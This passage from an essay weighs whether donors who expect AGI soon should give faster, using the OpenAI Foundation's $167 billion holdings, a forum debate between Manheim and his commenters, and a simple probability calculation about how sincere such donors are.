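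Whether waiting makes sense also depends on the type of problem. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) suggests that AI might cut the cost of solving a problem from $10 billion today to $5 billion in ten years, and that donors should therefore give more weight to irreversible problems. Losing control of AI would be about as irreversible as a problem can get, so the case for waiting is weakest for the AI safety work that these donors call urgent.

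A donor could still keep an emergency reserve, but in Cook and Corlouer's model, the hope of a useful last-minute push is not a reason to give less now. They modelled a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI from which funders learn exactly when it will arrive. A six-month warning, during which funders spent 10% of their money, made the outcome 36% better by the model's measure. It also raised the best rate of spending in the years before the warning.

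### Whether there is enough to fund

Even a donor who accepts the first two premises might not know what to fund. Tallinn said so in the "no plan" reply. The worry is reasonable, because doubling a grant to a ten-person research group doesn't produce ten more good researchers within a month.

People had a similar argument in 2026 about the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation has the same problem as individual donors, on a larger scale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its holdings. In March 2026 it announced that it would give at least $1 billion over the coming year.

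David Manheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, argued that the foundation should give tens of billions of dollars a year. He considered three possible futures. If OpenAI grows steadily, the foundation can give a great deal and still get richer. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, charity will matter less afterwards, so the foundation should spend the money before then. If AI turns out to be a bubble, the foundation should sell shares while the price is high.

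Michael Townsend questioned the first case in the comments, suggesting that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. Manheim replied that if the shares kept growing at that rate, the foundation could give $20 billion a year and lose only about 13% of its eventual wealth. That figure is roughly right if the foundation gives at the end of each year, since the loss over six years would then be about 11%. If it gives at the start of each year, it also misses a year's growth on each gift, and the loss is about 25%.

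Tobias Häberli argued that directing billions of dollars well is difficult, especially for a new foundation. Coefficient Giving started making grants long before it first directed $1 billion in a year. He wanted the OpenAI Foundation to publish ambitious targets, perhaps reaching 5% of its assets a year by 2028. Manheim thought that was far too slow for an organisation with such short AGI timelines. He suggested the foundation could give through GiveWell, GiveDirectly (which sends cash to poor people) and Coefficient while it hired its own staff. If GiveWell ran out of projects that save a life for about $5,000, it could raise its limit to $6,000 and fund many more.

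Manheim's answer is convincing for global health, where proven charities can expand quickly. But it doesn't show that AI safety could use billions as quickly, and he argued that the foundation should make OpenAI itself pay for alignment work. So a donor who cares about health as well as AI has good uses for a lot of money now, while one who cares only about AI safety may have far fewer.

Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* explains why the number of good projects might grow slowly. It predicts that a few organisations will become large enough to absorb at least $1 billion each over their lifetimes, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Funders would have to start many organisations to get a few big successes, as venture capitalists do. Founders are scarce, and so are people who can choose and support them in each field.

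But if founders and managers are scarce, a donor can spend money now to produce more of them. Manifund argues that early grants give new organisations time to work out what to do and to earn trust. These grants also give donors practice and results to learn from before they make bigger grants. A donor who waits until 2029 may be too late to get that experience, however much they spend.

MacAskill agrees with part of this. He distinguishes ordinary giving and investing from a third option, spending now on things that will let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks this option will often look best. Manifund agrees but thinks most ordinary grants already do this, because they help build organisations. The disagreement over 5% or 30–50% is therefore partly about how many of today's grants produce something that will be useful later.

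Some projects also take a long time no matter how much money they have. Another commenter on the forum version of Manifund's post gives the example of growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions, which takes at least as long as the crops need to grow. If the danger of war and pandemics rises shortly before AGI, as the commenter expects, somebody needs to pay for this work well in advance.

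Manifund also suggests looking beyond research charities. It puts spending on the 2026 US elections at $20 billion and thinks wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Politics can certainly absorb the money, but it is much less certain that the money would do good, since spending by a few AI billionaires could provoke a backlash against the policies they want.

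Spending too fast could also attract grifters or distort a field, as MacAskill and Davidson mention. A safety researcher might drop a promising but unfashionable idea because a rich funder is paying double for something else. These risks are a reason to increase spending in steps and check the results, but not to keep it low for years.

The OpenAI Foundation has since greatly increased its giving. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. So a new foundation can increase its approvals more than twentyfold in about a year, which supports Manheim's view. But $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's $167 billion in assets, and it is too early to know how much good the grants will do.

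In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, or about $307,000 each, that work on community services, arts and local journalism. This money was probably easier to give away than AI safety money would be, because those fields have thousands of established groups to choose from, while far fewer groups know how to stop an advanced AI system from deceiving its developers.

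### Other reasons to give slowly

A donor could accept all three premises and still give slowly, perhaps because they also care about other causes. Someone who wants to spend a third of their fortune on AI safety and the rest on animals and poverty might see no reason to hurry with the other two thirds.

Funding other causes explains a small AI budget better than it explains slow giving overall, because a donor can fund several causes quickly at once. Many of those causes are also urgent. For example, children will die of malaria this year even if AI makes the disease cheaper to eliminate in ten years.

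A donor may also be unable to sell their shares, like the Anthropic co-founders during their lock-up. A donor who could sell but keeps the shares because they might rise is making an investment decision, which is closer to MacAskill's argument for waiting.

A donor's public statements may also be stronger than their private beliefs. Someone may say AGI is close because it helps win support for regulation, because a vivid warning gets more attention than a careful probability, or because their friends all talk that way. People who run AI companies may also want to attract investors.

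Outsiders can also attribute a belief to the wrong person. Manheim based part of his argument on OpenAI's very short stated timelines, and Häberli asked whether the foundation's board shares them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the board and expects AGI soon, but much less is known about the other seven members' views. Manheim conceded the point was good but added that only very long timelines would justify giving so slowly.

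Most of these explanations would leave traces that outsiders could look for:

| Why the donor gives slowly | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The AGI date is uncertain | Larger gifts in the early years, with a reserve for later dates |
| The donor plans to buy AI labour | A plan for spending quickly, and perhaps an irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation |
| Good projects are scarce | Heavy spending on training and new organisations, and bigger grants soon after better projects appear |
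| The donor cares about other causes | High total giving, with a modest share for AI safety |
| The assets are hard to sell | A jump in giving soon after the restrictions end |
| Public statements are stronger than private beliefs | Slow giving that continues after the donor can sell and has good projects to fund, without any plan for the money |

An irrevocable transfer would be informative because a donor who plans to wait may later change their mind and keep the money. MacAskill and Davidson discuss this risk and suggest handing control to independent foundations with binding rules. A donor who did this would still be giving slowly, since no charity would have the money yet, but would find it much harder to back out.

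The last row of the table is the hardest to establish, because a donor might have a plan and keep it private. Several explanations can also be true at once. A donor might own shares they can't sell, care about malaria and slightly exaggerate how soon they expect AGI.

Slow giving is weak evidence of insincerity if sincere donors would often give slowly too. Suppose an observer thinks it is 50% likely that a certain donor really expects AGI soon. The observer also thinks that 70% of donors who expect AGI soon would give slowly anyway, for reasons like those above, compared with 90% of donors who don't expect it soon. Learning that this donor gives slowly should lower the observer's estimate only from 50% to 44%:

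0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44%

If the observer thought only 20% of sincere donors would give slowly, the estimate would fall to 18%. The inference therefore depends on how good the reasons for waiting are and how many donors would act on them.

Other sacrifices can be better evidence of a donor's beliefs than the pace of their giving. A donor might give up a powerful job to work on AI safety, publicly criticise a company whose shares they own, or turn down investments that would speed up AI. Even these choices are stronger evidence of how dangerous the donor thinks AI is than of when they expect AGI.
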